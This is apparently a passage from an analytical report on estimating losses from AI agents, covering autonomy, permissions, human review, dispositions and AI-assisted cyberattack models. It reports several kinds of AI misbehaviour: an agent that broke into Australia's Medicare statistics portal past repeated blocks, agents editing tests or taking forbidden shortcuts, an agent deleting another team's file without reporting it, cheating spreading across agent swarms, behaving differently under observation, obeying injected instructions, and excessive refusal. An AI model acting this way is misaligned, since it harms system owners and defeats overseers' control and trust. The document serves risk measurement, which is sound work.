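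Fallbacks can also fail because too many firms need them at once. If 400 firms switch to the same second provider within an hour, its service may slow down or stop. Each firm's loss then depends partly on how many others the event hit, which an ordinary damage function does not allow for. The analyst can include the overload in the event by recording a longer outage at each firm. Adjusting the damage function as well would count the overload twice.

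### Does reach belong to the model because developers choose it?

Developers set a model's price, decide where to sell it and may publish its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. One could therefore argue that reach is as much a property of the model as its error rate. The EU AI Act includes reach among its criteria for designating models.

Breadth of deployment can be exposure even if an AI developer chooses it. A property developer chooses how many houses to build on a coast, and those houses are still exposure to the storm. Knowing who makes that choice can help identify who is able to reduce the risk, and perhaps who should pay for it, but it doesn't determine whether breadth is hazard or exposure. A model that fails on one task in a million has the same failure rate with 100 customers as with 400, if they use it for the same tasks. Its developer also has only partial control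 over its reach, because other companies decide whether to build on it and anyone can copy published weights.

Broader deployment does affect the hazard, since more use brings more failures and larger footprints. An analyst can include both effects and still record the failure rate per task, the number of tasks and the list of dependent firms separately. If the AI model gains customers, only the number of tasks and the list of firms need to change.

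The number of users can also differ greatly from the number of people at risk. Trout and colleagues describe Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic unveiled in April 2026 that could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser. A criminal with access to such a model could harm people who had never used it. Restricting access would reduce the opportunities for misuse and therefore the event frequency, but a single attack could still reach just as many vulnerable computers.

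## Is autonomy part of the hazard or of the vulnerability?

A criminal could do more harm with a model like Claude Mythos Preview if it could carry out a whole attack without help. People call this ability autonomy, but they also use the word for an office agent that has its own login to the payments system, or one whose work nobody checks. Ability, permissions and lack of review affect different components of a loss estimate. Ability affects the hazard, because a model that can complete a long attack, or carry a mistake through many steps, can produce stronger events. Permissions determine which assets the agent can reach, which is exposure. Review is a barrier between the agent's action and the asset, so removing it raises vulnerability.

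### Ability: how long a task can it finish?

METR, an independent evaluator, measures ability by task length. It estimates how long tasks would take a person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The tests involve no human help and no real-world consequences, so differences in permissions and review don't affect the result. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, is nearly five hours, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). That figure is already old, and Trout and colleagues say the length of task agents can complete unaided doubles about every four months. At that rate, five hours would become 40 within a year.

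Task length describes what a model could do, not the intensity of a particular event, since a model capable of a week's work can still delete a folder with one command. An analyst would need to measure the intensity of each event separately, perhaps by counting the commands the agent carried out before it stopped. There is no agreed scale for this yet, and Leung and colleagues pointed out the same gap for flaws in shared models.

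Greater ability can also make events rarer. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, doubled its success rate on the hardest tasks the company's staff gave it.

Trout and colleagues think the worst AI incidents are becoming more severe, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful death suits in 2025, because ability has grown faster than reliability. That may be right, but if people also began confiding in chatbots about more serious matters, exposure would have risen even if the models had not changed, and it would be wrong to attribute the whole trend to ability.

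### Permissions: what can it reach?

A deployer can measure an agent's permissions by listing the accounts, folders and networks its credentials give it access to, with the value of each. Published figures measure permissions much less directly. Anthropic analysed nearly a million tool calls (single actions, such as running a program or sending a message) by its customers' agents. Almost half were for software engineering. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer, but one mistaken payment can cost more than thousands of faulty edits.

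About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard. Anthropic counts both restricted permissions and human approval as safeguards, so an analyst can't use the 80% to measure either exposure or vulnerability.

In a sample of 500,000 completed Claude Code turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops), 12% of the stops were to request missing credentials or access, and 11% were to get approval. An agent can therefore have the ability to do a task but lack the permission, or have both and still wait for a person.

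### Review: who checks before an action takes effect?

Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings. According to Anthropic, people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for beginners. Many had apparently switched from approving every step to watching and interrupting, so the approval rate alone would exaggerate the decline in oversight. An interruption is weaker protection than an approval, though, because some damage may already have happened.

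Neither rate reveals how many harmful actions people stop. About a third of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and others happened because the agent was slow or the user already had enough help. If r is the share of harmful actions that someone reviews, and c is the chance that the reviewer catches one, then

share of harmful actions that get through = 1 − r × c

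Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. If that involvement always meant a proper review, and reviewers caught 80% of the harmful actions they reviewed (an invented figure), 30% of harmful actions would get through on the simplest tasks and 46% on highly complex ones.

The catch rate probably falls as requests pile up. According to a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. The software developer Simon Willison argues that people who must click "OK" every few steps will not keep an agent safe. He prefers Claude Code's auto mode, an alternative to constant human approval, although he notes that it would not have prevented the action in 11% of cases. If that rate held for all harmful actions, auto mode would let through about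 a third as many as the reviewers on simple tasks in the example above. An agent with no human reviewer could then leave its deployer less vulnerable than one with a reviewer. But the rate may not hold against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, because attackers can keep trying new wording.

Review can be counted under either hazard or vulnerability, depending on how the event is defined. In the earlier example of an agent that pays bills, the event was money leaving the account, so a monitor that blocked malfunctions lowered event frequency. Here, the event is the attempted action, so review is part of vulnerability. An attempt that a reviewer blocks causes no loss but still counts as an event, just as a storm that passes over sturdy houses is still a storm. Counting attempts is more convenient because the hazard estimate then stays the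 same when a model moves from a deployer with careful reviewers to one with none. Car engineers similarly rate a driver's chance of averting a crash separately from how bad the crash would be.

### What do autonomy scales combine?

Anthropic also had its model Claude score the autonomy of tool calls from 1 to 10. A low score means the agent appears to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score means it is operating independently. An agent could score high because it planned a difficult task for itself or because nobody was supervising an easy one, so the scale combines how much the agent uses its abilities with how little it is supervised.

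The autonomy scale leaves out the value of what the agent can reach. Agents that sent meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy, while agents that retrieved patients' medical records scored 3.2. On a separate scale for the harm an error could cause, the reminder agents scored 1.7 and the medical records agents 4.4. An insurer that set prices by autonomy score would charge more to cover the reminder agents. The scores are also uncertain, since Anthropic could not always tell real actions from simulated ones.

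Definitions of an AI agent differ in the same way. Anthropic defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, which is a matter of permission. Trout and colleagues require that it form plans and "take consequential actions in the world with limited or no human oversight", which combines ability, permission and lack of review. A coding assistant whose user approves every edit is an agent under the first definition but arguably not under the second. If an insurance policy used the second definition, a firm could change whether it was covered just by adding a reviewer.

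Of the frameworks compared earlier, Wisakanto and colleagues' framework and the EU's code of practice both separate what a system can do from what it is allowed to do, which makes them easier to use in a loss estimate than a single autonomy score.

### One coding agent in several settings

Suppose a firm uses a coding agent that attempts a harmful action four times a year (all figures here are invented). With read-only access, the agent can leak confidential code worth $100,000. With write access, it can also damage the firm's live systems, which brings the value within reach to $2 million. An attempt that nobody stops destroys 5% of the value within reach, and a reviewer who must approve every action stops 80% of harmful attempts.

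| Setting | Harmful attempts a year | Value in reach | Average share lost | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access, no approval | 4 | $100,000 | 5% | $20,000 |
| Write access with approval | 4 | $2 million | 1% | $80,000 |
| Write access without approval | 4 | $2 million | 5% | $400,000 |
| Write access without approval, more capable model | 2 | $2 million | 10% | $400,000 |

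Moving from read-only access to write access with approval changes two components at once. Exposure rises twentyfold, but the new reviewer cuts the average share lost by four-fifths, so the expected loss only quadruples. A manager who saw only the totals might conclude that write access was fairly safe, because the totals don't show how much loss the reviewer prevents. Comparing the two settings without approval isolates the effect of write access, which raises the expected loss from $20,000 to $400,000.

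Removing approval changes only vulnerability and makes the expected loss five times as large. The worst single loss is $100,000 with or without approval, because the reviewer prevents some losses but doesn't shrink the rest.

The more capable model changes only the hazard. It makes half as many harmful attempts, but each destroys 10% of the value in reach. The expected loss stays the same, but a single event now costs $200,000, which is more than a firm with $150,000 in reserve can cover from that reserve.

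An analyst could count the reviewer twice, just as they could with the filter described earlier. Multiplying the 0.8 harmful actions a year that get past the reviewer by the 1% average share would give an expected loss of $16,000 instead of $80,000.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which is run by the agency Services Australia.

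OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the access happened during internal training and evaluation. So the agent had no customers, and the agency it harmed didn't need to use OpenAI's products to be exposed.

OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions through its public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records, personal information or credentials. AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* adds that the agent reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks.

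| Component | Known | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Event frequency | OpenAI found the breach in a review spanning billions of training and evaluation runs | How many of those runs combined a similar task with similar access |
| Intensity | The agent made the server carry out its instructions | How much skill the flaw required |
| Exposure | Internal files on a server that the public could reach | What those files were worth, and what else the agent could have reached |
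| Vulnerability at the portal | A flaw let outsiders run instructions without a password | Whether anyone else had used the flaw |
| Vulnerability through lack of review | The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and OpenAI documented the breach almost two months later | Which safeguards were missing, and whether a reviewer would have stopped the agent |

The breach shows that permissions can be a poor guide to exposure. The agent could use the internet, but Services Australia had not given it access to the internal files. An analyst who listed only the data the agent had permission to read would have missed those files. It is safer to define exposure as everything the agent's tools can connect to, and to treat passwords and access blocks as part of vulnerability. The agent's skill at getting past them counts as intensity, and its tendency to keep trying after being blocked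 is a disposition.

The missing safeguards are harder to classify. Their absence belongs under vulnerability if they were outside checks on the agent's actions, but under hazard if they were refusals that OpenAI trains into its public models.

Whether OpenAI's own checks belong in hazard or vulnerability also depends on who is making the estimate. A check inside OpenAI reduces the number of attacks that reach Services Australia, so the agency's insurer could reasonably include it in event frequency. OpenAI's liability insurer would start from the AI agent's attempts and include the same check in vulnerability. An analyst combining the two estimates would have to remove the check from one of them to avoid counting it twice.

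Review after the event did not prevent the breach. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened. The agency then took five days to confirm the flaw, and other attackers could have used it in the meantime.

Suppose the breach required a skilled agent, internet access, a flawed server and the lack of an effective check. Changing any one of these conditions would have prevented the whole loss, so the Shapley method described earlier would assign a quarter of the blame to each. That equal split doesn't help in deciding what to fix, because the decision depends on how much each remedy costs and how many other breaches it would prevent.

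The Australian government's review favours remedies that don't depend on any particular model's skill. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) recommends in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* that agencies limit internet-facing systems where possible, which would reduce exposure, and cut back on outdated technology, which should reduce vulnerability. It also concludes that the incident mattered less for its immediate cyber impact than for what it revealed about the country's preparedness, so the political reaction would be a poor measure of the event's intensity. According to White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, described new internal measures to parliament in October, so an estimate based on the company's June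 safeguards would also be out of date.

### Do ability, permission and lack of review rise together?

One might object that this split of autonomy is artificial, because deployers give more capable models more freedom. There is some evidence that they do. At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 while its success rate on hard tasks doubled.

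Autonomy and capability can rise together, but in Anthropic's data they also move separately. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code (the top 0.1%) nearly doubled in length, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth, whereas growth driven only by capability should have jumped with each new model. From mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, though there was no sign that the models had become less capable. Anthropic suggests that the fall may be due to new users, who doubled the user base by mid-February, and to a return to more tightly defined work after the holidays.

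Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". If that is right, users could quickly remove approvals or widen permissions without waiting for a better model. A loss estimate that used model ability as a proxy for hazard, exposure and vulnerability would not reflect the change.

The estimate still has to include the correlation between agents' capability and their permissions. If the most capable agents also have the broadest permissions, an insurer that multiplied the average value within agents' reach by the average share lost would charge too little. The same error would occur on the coast where the weakest houses stood in the windiest places.

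The objection is stronger when the only evidence is past incidents. If every capable agent in the records also had broad permissions and no reviewer, no statistical method could separate the effects of capability, permissions and lack of review. People run the same model in Claude Code with and without approvals, which provides some variation, but those who turn approvals off tend to be more experienced and may take on harder tasks. A firm could get better evidence by randomly requiring approval for some of a set of similar tasks and comparing how many harmful actions take effect with and without it.

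## Where do a model's own dispositions belong?

The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was disposed to keep trying after the site blocked it. Another agent with the same skill and internet access might have stopped and reported the block. In a loss estimate, capability mainly determines intensity, while a disposition to act harmfully belongs mainly under event frequency, because it determines how often an agent capable of harm attempts it.

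The expected number of events a year is

events = opportunities × P(attempt | opportunity) × P(success | attempt)

An opportunity is an occasion when the agent could take the harmful action, such as a task it could finish by editing the test that checks its work. The second term is the disposition, and the third is the chance that the attempt works technically. Review still counts under vulnerability because the third term covers only what happens before any reviewer sees the attempt.

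Suppose a firm's agents have 20,000 opportunities a year to cause harm, and 10% of their attempts succeed. Their disposition is the share of opportunities in which they make an attempt. A model with a disposition of 0.8% would make 160 attempts and cause 16 harmful events, while a model with a disposition of 8% would make 1,600 attempts and cause 160. The typical event is no worse with the second model, so an analyst who also raised the intensity because that model seems more dangerous would count the disposition twice.

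Capability affects the third term as well as intensity. This is consistent with the rule proposed earlier, because a more skilled agent can succeed more often and do more with each success.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar product, multiplying how often a chain of events starts by the probability that it runs to the end and the harm that results. In the paper's cyberattack models, people start the chain, so the paper estimates the number of attackers and how many attempts each makes in a year. When the AI agent itself starts the chain, the number of opportunities it has and its disposition to act on them replace those two figures.

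A disposition belongs under intensity if it changes how drastic an agent's action is, rather than whether the agent acts at all. For example, a reckless agent might delete a whole folder when deleting one file would have been enough.

### Measuring willingness apart from skill

This assignment is only useful if researchers can measure a disposition separately from capability. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) did so by giving agents two tools and telling them that both would achieve the same result. One tool was safe, and the other broke an explicit rule, for example by giving the agent extra privileges to read a log. Using the harmful tool took no extra skill, so the choice reflected the model's disposition.

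The test has 979 scenarios, each run under six kinds of pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of money. The safe tool always returns an error, and the pressure rises in twelve steps. On average, models used the harmful tool in 46.9% of scenarios. Without pressure, the rate was much lower for most models, including OpenAI's o3 at 2.2%. Sehwag and colleagues found that a model's general capability was only weakly related to its score.

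The disposition was sensitive to wording, though. When the harmful tool had a harmless-sounding name, the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though its description and warnings stayed the same.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on office-style jobs that each had an official route and a forbidden or questionable shortcut. Software recorded separately whether the model finished the job and whether it took the shortcut. In one job, the model had to prevent a budget shortfall from slowing down a cloud service. When the official route was blocked and the budget was still 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team's budget, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

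The models took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those. Blocking the official route raised the number of runs with shortcuts from 4 to 37 out of 210. Telling the agent that the job was critical made no difference. The models used an allowed shortcut 7.6 percentage points less often when it was no longer useful.

Even this design doesn't completely separate disposition from skill. An agent needs some skill to get around a blocked official route, so a less capable model could look better behaved than it is. A model with a clean record may also still take shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none in 168 runs each, but if the runs were independent, the true rate for either model could still be as high as about 1.8% at 95% confidence. In the example above, that would mean up to about 35 events a year.

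A single rate also hides how much a disposition depends on the task. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a system that prefers red and has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. They model the chance of doing a task correctly as

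P(correct) ∝ σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the disposition, b₁ and b₂ are the limits of the range that suits the task, a sets how sharply performance falls outside that range, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The first factor lowers performance when the disposition is too weak, and the second lowers it when the disposition is too strong.

In one study, dispositions estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others, and combining them with capability gave better predictions than either alone. This is good evidence for keeping disposition and capability as separate inputs. But the study covered only four dispositions, including colour preference and introversion, which are very different from a tendency to sabotage. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) builds on this work with a more general set of scales.

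### Per run, per pass or per opportunity?

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lists how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, the two rates used in the example above.

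The gap between the best and worst models is too wide to be due to chance, but the individual rates are imprecise. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, whose measured rate is 4.1%. With 20,000 opportunities and a 10% success rate, that range implies 24 to 156 events.

These are rates per run, but the formula uses a rate per opportunity. The two are equal only if each run contains exactly one opportunity. If a run contains several, the rate per run is the chance of at least one attempt, which follows the earlier formula for at least one failure in several tasks. With four opportunities in each run, a rate of 8% per run means only 2.1% per opportunity, which gives about 41 events for the firm's 20,000 opportunities. An analyst who used 8% in the formula would get 160, which is too high because the rate per run already includes all four chances to cheat.

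*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) shows how much a cheating rate can depend on its denominator, even within one study. Kouremetis ran 22 models on 23 hacking exercises, and some models looked up published solutions or read the answer from the test's own files. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed in 41.5% of runs but solved the exercise honestly in only 26.1%. Cheating produced the pass in the other 15.4% of runs, which is 37.1% of passes. The rate per pass also depends on skill, because it would fall if the models solved more exercises honestly while cheating in just as many runs.

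| Study | Behaviour | Rate is per | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Cheating on ordinary tasks | Run, averaged over 25 scenarios | 0.8% to 62.8%, depending on the model |
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | Taking a shortcut | Run | 5.1% |
| Sehwag and colleagues | Using a harmful tool under pressure | Scenario of up to 156 interactions | 46.9% |
| Kouremetis | Passing by cheating | Run | 15.4% |
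| Kouremetis | Passing by cheating | Pass | 37.1% |

The third row has the longest runs. A constant 0.4% chance per interaction would add up to 46.9% over 156 interactions, although many models gave in soon after the pressure began. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests both single tasks and chains of tasks, and a rate per chain would need the same conversion before anyone compared it with a rate per task.

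Attempts may also depend on one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When the shared record of teammates' work was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

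A cheat that spreads to 50 agents is one event with a footprint of 50, because the copies have a single cause. Also including the copies in the attempt rate would count the spread twice. For example, a catalogue should record the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as one event, not 1,200, even though Faisal reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages about ways to fool an automatic scorer.

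### Obeying an attacker and refusing a user

Some dispositions make a system vulnerable to events that someone else starts. Suppose an attacker emails a firm's office agent a hidden instruction to forward the payroll file, and each leak would cost the firm $50,000. The attacker starts the event, so the agent's tendency to obey belongs under the vulnerability of the firm's system, as a weak lock would. With 200 such emails a year, an agent that obeys 2% of them costs the firm $200,000 a year, and one that obeys 10% costs it $1 million. If the analyst also included those leaks in the agent's own harmful attempts, each leak would be counted twice.

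A model can do well on one of these tendencies and badly on the other. Google's newest Gemini models cheated more often than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models, but Faisal lists them among the strongest against injected instructions. A combined "misbehaviour score" would average an event frequency with a vulnerability, and the vulnerability part would be of little use to a firm whose agent never reads outside messages.

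The denominator also matters when interpreting attack success rates. Faisal writes that attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded in "94.3% of 15 attempts", but 94.3% of 15 is not a whole number. The figure may be the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. If so, and if the attempts were independent, each had about a 17% chance of success.

Refusal is a disposition that works as a safeguard. When someone asks a model for help with a chemical weapon, the harmful intent comes from the user, and the model's refusal prevents the harmful event or at least makes it harder to cause. Gray Swan puts the chance that a single attack breaks this safeguard at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. These rates are per attack, so they don't measure how often a model does harm in ordinary work.

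A trained refusal stays with the model whoever deploys it, so it is simplest to include it in event frequency. The analyst must then leave it out of vulnerability, as with the filter described earlier.

How well refusals hold up against a persistent attacker is less clear. Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break models, and lists 5.7 million messages from 4,508 people. Only 2.8% of the messages broke a safeguard, but 26% of the people broke one at least once. If every message had the same independent 2.8% chance, someone who sent the average of about 1,260 messages would almost certainly succeed. Some contestants were presumably much more skilled than others, and many may have sent only a few messages. An estimate of misuse should therefore start from the number of attackers and their skill, because a fixed success rate per message would be misleading.

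A model can also refuse too much. If it declines to restart a hospital's computers because the commands look like an attack, the refusal is a harmful event and needs its own frequency estimate.

### Choosing the moment

The formula gives a number of events, which the analyst then combines with their intensity. Multiplying the average number of events by their average intensity works if the agent acts without regard to how much damage it would do, but not if it waits for the moment of greatest effect.

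Suppose an agent has 1,000 chances a year to disable a server. In 990 of them the outage would last one hour, and in the other ten, during major upgrades, it would last 100 hours. Every attempt succeeds, and each hour of outage costs $10,000. An agent that acts on a random 1% of its chances makes ten attempts and causes an expected 19.9 hours of outage, or $199,000 in losses. An agent that acts only during the ten upgrades also has an attempt rate of 1%, but it causes 1,000 hours of outage, or $10 million in losses.

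The second agent could easily pass a test. In 100 chances chosen at random, there is a 37% probability that none falls during an upgrade, and the agent would then have a perfect record. The remedy is to estimate the disposition separately at each level of intensity:

expected loss = sum over levels of [ opportunities × P(attempt) × P(success) × loss per event ]

There is little evidence that current models time their actions in this way. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no coherent planning against users' intentions in their transcripts, and higher stakes didn't lead to more shortcuts. However, those stakes were the consequences of failing the job, not the damage the agent could do. In PropensityBench, models used the harmful tool more often after messages suggesting that nobody would check their actions, but the safe tool was also failing throughout. Testing high-impact opportunities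 separately would be prudent even if the average rate is low.

### From tests to real work

Tests of a model's disposition to misbehave usually give it an opportunity to do so. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a programming environment in which agents "can easily reward hack", for example by editing the test files. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) has loopholes planted in ordinary computing tasks so that software can detect cheating automatically. This is a sensible way to study rare behaviour, since researchers would otherwise have to watch many tasks in which nothing could go wrong. But the resulting rate of misbehaviour applies only to tasks that offer an opportunity for it.

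Suppose the firm's agents do 2 million tasks a year, and 1% of those tasks offer a harmful shortcut. That gives the 20,000 opportunities in the first example and, at a disposition of 8%, 160 events. Applying the 8% to all 2 million tasks would give 16,000 events.

The kind of opportunity matters as well as the number. In *Instrumental Choices*, agents took the shortcut in 1.9% of baseline runs and 17.6% of runs with the official route blocked. The weighted rate would be 2.7% if the official route were blocked in 5% of opportunities in real work, and 9.8% if it were blocked in half of them. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues warn that their results could mislead people who treat them as estimates of risk in deployment.

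Results for one model can differ widely between tests. Claude Opus 4.6, which took no shortcuts in that study, tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites this figure from the evaluator METR. The tests offered different temptations, so neither rate describes the model's general disposition.

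The deployer's instructions also change the rate. In the hacking exercises, the strictest warning cut Kouremetis's overall measure of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more when told not to. A published rate is therefore hard to apply without knowing the prompt used to measure it.

Models can recognise some tests and may behave differently when they do. If a model behaves better under observation, the rate of harmful behaviour measured in tests would be too low. The rate could be too high if the model treats an obvious test as a game with no victims. Researchers can look for remarks about testing in a model's transcript, but a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

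More realistic tests should help. *AutoHoney* (2026) describes a system that places opportunities for sabotage in real production code. That makes the setting more like ordinary work, but the researchers still choose how often the opportunity arises.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users described in public posts and rates 3.4% of them as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and nobody knows how many opportunities the agents had, so we can't calculate an event rate from them. The 3.4% figure may also be too high, because people are more likely to post about a deleted database than a deleted comment.

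A deployer could fill part of this gap by randomly sampling 1,000 ordinary tasks and counting those that offered a harmful shortcut. If ten did, the deployer could estimate the opportunity rate at roughly 1%. Ten opportunities would be far too few to measure a disposition of 0.8% or even 8%, so the deployer would still need test results to estimate the disposition.

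## Can the components be told apart when they influence each other?

Nobody can sample the plans of criminals who use AI the way a deployer can sample its own agents' tasks to find out how often they could do harm. The criminals' plans depend on what potential victims own and how well they protect it, and victims change their defences after an attack. An analyst can still separate hazard, exposure and vulnerability, but only by measuring each one, because many combinations of the three would produce the same total loss.

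### A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

One of the first attempts to put numbers on AI-assisted cybercrime comes from SaferAI, a research organisation. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In each scenario,

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

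To estimate the effect of AI, the study linked each factor to an AI model's score on one of two tests. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that a model must detect, exploit or patch. For ransomware attacks on small firms, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how the factors would change as AI solved harder tasks. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five invented experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

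Both groups estimated the small-firm scenario, so their answers can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But the simulated experts often gave lower estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, by as much as 70%. The loss estimates for the other scenarios may therefore be too low.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the modelled risk was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. No single factor explained most of the change across scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

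The modelled risk fell for ransomware attacks on large firms and for state espionage. One reason is that the simulated experts thought current AI tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers. The other is statistical. The study calculates the mean of a quantity from its lowest value a, most likely value m and highest value b:

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

With a range of 1 to 20 attackers and a best guess of 2, the mean is 4.8. If an estimator keeps that best guess but narrows the range to 1 to 5, the mean falls to 2.3. The simulated experts often narrowed skewed ranges this way, so the two decreases are weak evidence that AI made those attacks less harmful.

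Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and the figures are also out of date. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. That is nearly a sixfold increase in a year, and two later models exceeded the trend. One of them, Claude Mythos Preview, has essentially saturated Cybench, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Once a test is saturated, its score stays the same while AI keeps improving, so a risk model that relies on the score would attribute any further rise in losses to something else.

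### Four factors, three components

The event here is an attempted attack, as it was for the coding agent. The study's factors then correspond to the components as follows.

| Factor in the study | Component |
|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Event frequency |
| Attempts per attacker | Event frequency |
| Probability of success | Hazard (the attacker's skill) and vulnerability (the target's defences) |
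| Damage per success | Exposure (the value within reach) and vulnerability (the share lost), with the share also depending on intensity |

The probability of success could double because attackers wrote better malware or because firms stopped updating their software. Similarly, damage of $200,000 could be 2% of $10 million or 20% of $1 million. AI could raise the study's damage factor by helping gangs break into richer firms, which would increase the value within reach, or by helping them destroy backups too, which would increase the share lost. A firm would need different protection in each case.

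Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, adapted this structure to compare the danger levels at which AI companies promise extra safeguards. They multiply the number of attacks by the probability of success and the harm per success. Their central calculations hold harm per success fixed, so AI can raise losses only by increasing the number of attacks or their chance of success. This simplifies the calculation, but if an AI helped attackers destroy backups, the extra harm from each successful attack would be left out.

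### Crediting a factor is different from crediting AI

Murray and colleagues divide the increase in risk among the four factors using Shapley values on a logarithmic scale, which give the same split as the logarithmic method described earlier. In an invented example, AI doubles the number of attackers, raises attempts per attacker by a quarter, quadruples the probability of success and leaves damage unchanged, so the annual loss rises from $1 million to $10 million. Under this method, the probability of success accounts for 60% of the growth, the number of attackers for 30% and attempts per attacker for 10%.

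AI caused the whole $9 million increase, because nothing else changed. The percentages show which factors AI acted through. They would be the same if a war or a fall in policing had changed the factors by the same amounts. As explained earlier, they also don't show how much a defence would save.

In the study, all the uplift is due to AI by design, because the experts compare attackers who use AI with attackers who don't. Changes in real losses from one year to the next can't be attributed to AI in the same way, because ransom payments, policing and working habits may all have changed along with AI.

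A common cause also makes the factors rise together. If gangs that use AI both attack more often and succeed more often, multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate underestimates the average number of successful attacks, because it leaves out the covariance described earlier. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by estimating each factor for a given test score. Their simulation also draws all the factors from one expert at a time, which keeps a pessimist's high estimates together.

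Most current AI risk models assume that their parameters are independent, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. The paper argues that this assumption is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at creating malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection.

### Preparation and safeguards

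Murray and colleagues estimate an attack's probability of success by breaking it into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Two of its categories, researching the target and acquiring tools, cover preparation. The researchers sometimes set the probability of success for these steps at 100%, because an attack that has begun must have got past them. Attackers who fail to prepare at all lower the number of attempts instead, and better preparation raises the probability of success in later steps.

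For example, a gang might use AI to research a firm's staff and so double the share who click on a phishing link, from 2% to 4%. If preparation is fixed at 100%, the whole improvement appears in the access step. An expert who also doubled the preparation score, from 50% to 100%, would count the research twice and quadruple the estimate. The study sometimes fixes evading defences at 100% too, because later steps already depend on it.

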